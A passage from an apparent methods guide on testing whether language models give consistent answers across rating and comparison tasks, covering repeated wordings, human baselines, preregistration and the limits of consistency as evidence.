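4. Repeat each task with varied wording and answer order. Four wordings in two orders give eight versions, and someone should read them all for changes of meaning such as "put first". Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, recommend a new, independent query for every item, because a model that rates a whole list at once may adjust later ratings to earlier ones. To detect this, they suggest running the list in two different orders. If the two sets of ratings correlate below 0.96, the items are probably influencing each other, or the ratings cover too narrow a range. They also warn that many commercial models give slightly different answers even at a temperature of 0, so it is worth repeating some identical prompts too.

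5. Predict one task's answers from the other's. The size ratings should predict which animal wins each size comparison. Suppose they get 85% of the choices right. That figure needs an upper and a lower reference point. For the upper one, choices made with half of the wordings might predict 90% of the choices made with the other half. For the lower one, danger ratings might predict 60% of the size choices. The size ratings then achieve 25 of the 30 points available, or 83%. The researcher should fix the direction of the prediction in advance, because a program that may learn any relationship could learn that low ratings mean large animals, and so hide the fact that the model reads the scale backwards. The prediction should also allow one task to be harder than the other, since a harder task can hurt weakly known items most even when both tasks draw on the same knowledge (as with the interaction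 between facts and formats described earlier).

6. Run people on identical tasks. They should see the same items, instructions, examples and answer options, and each person should do both tasks. Comparing an average over many people with a single run of a model would favour people, so it is better to calculate consistency for each person first and then describe the range, which also shows whether the model falls outside it.

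7. Add internal evidence where there is access. With an open model, researchers can try the intervention suggested earlier for the snake and the saw, this time making the cow count as larger in the size choices and checking whether its size rating rises too. The search for what to change should use only the choices, without the penalty on effects in other formats that Elhelo and colleagues used. A change of the same strength to something unrelated should leave both sets of answers roughly as they were.

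Few projects will manage all seven steps. The last is impossible for outsiders with most commercial models, and the sixth costs money. The first five require only a list of items and enough queries. In the example, eight versions of both tasks for both properties come to 640 ratings and 12,480 choices. (Presenting each pair in both orders is already part of the eight versions.)

### What to report

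The report should give the reliability of each task, the correlation between tasks before and after correction, and the full table of results by property and task, because a single average can hide a reversal like the one between Llama and Qwen. It should also give the results for each wording, the share of invalid answers, the results of the competence checks, and the model's exact version and settings. A list of the items on which the tasks disagree most is also useful, because it may reveal an ambiguous name or a second sense of a word that no statistic would show.

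Khan and colleagues recommend registering the design before running it, as many social scientists do. With eight wordings, two tasks and several ways to score them, a researcher could find a combination that supports almost any conclusion. Registration also forces a decision about what would count as failure:

| Claim | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| The model uses one ordering by size in both tasks | It passes the competence checks, but the corrected correlation is clearly below 1, or danger ratings predict size choices as well as size ratings do |
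| The model knows the sizes, but the rating task hides them | Clearer labels and worked examples don't bring its ratings closer to its choices |
| The two tasks draw on entirely separate knowledge | Changing what the size choices depend on also shifts the size ratings in the matching direction |
| The model is less consistent than people | People who do the identical tasks show a similar gap |

"Clearly below 1" needs a numerical definition, such as a confidence interval that lies wholly below 0.9. The exact threshold is a matter of judgement, but the test is only fair if researchers choose it before seeing the results. An imprecise result, such as an interval from 0.5 to 1, counts neither for nor against the claim, and means the study needs more items or more wordings.

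### Agreement without accuracy

A model can pass all of these tests and still be wrong. If it has learned that a wolverine is larger than a wolf, it will rate the wolverine higher and also choose it in a comparison. Consistency is evidence that the model uses the same information in both tasks, but checking whether that information is correct requires real body weights. A model can also give consistent answers because it misunderstood the question, as when Gemini put numbers in order instead of expressing a preference.

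Agreement is also weaker evidence when a model has been trained to agree. Li and colleagues, for example, trained a model's answers to agree with its own checks of those answers. Other training aims for agreement between different wordings of a question, as in RoParQ, a 2025 project cited by Faghih and colleagues that aims to make models robust to paraphrasing.

Suppose that, without training on the two tasks, 90% of models with a single ordering by size would pass a consistency test, as would 30% of models with a separate ordering for each task. If both kinds of model were equally common, a pass would raise the probability that a model has a single ordering from 50% to 75%. Now suppose that training on the two tasks raises the pass rates to 95% and 85%. A pass would then raise the probability only to 53%, because a model with separate orderings could have learned to make them match.

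After a model is trained on one task, its consistency across tasks needs testing again. Conde and colleagues found that models' estimates of how familiar words are had a correlation of 0.8 with human ratings, and 0.9 after training on such ratings. This helps researchers who need the ratings, but the models' other answers about the same words may not have changed to match.

Outside researchers usually can't tell what agreement training a commercial model has had. They can make the test harder to pass by including a task developers are unlikely to have trained on, such as asking which animals would fit through a given door. With an open model, they could also invent an animal, train the model on its weight in only one format, and then ask for the weight in another. If the model answered correctly, it couldn't have learned the fact separately for each format.
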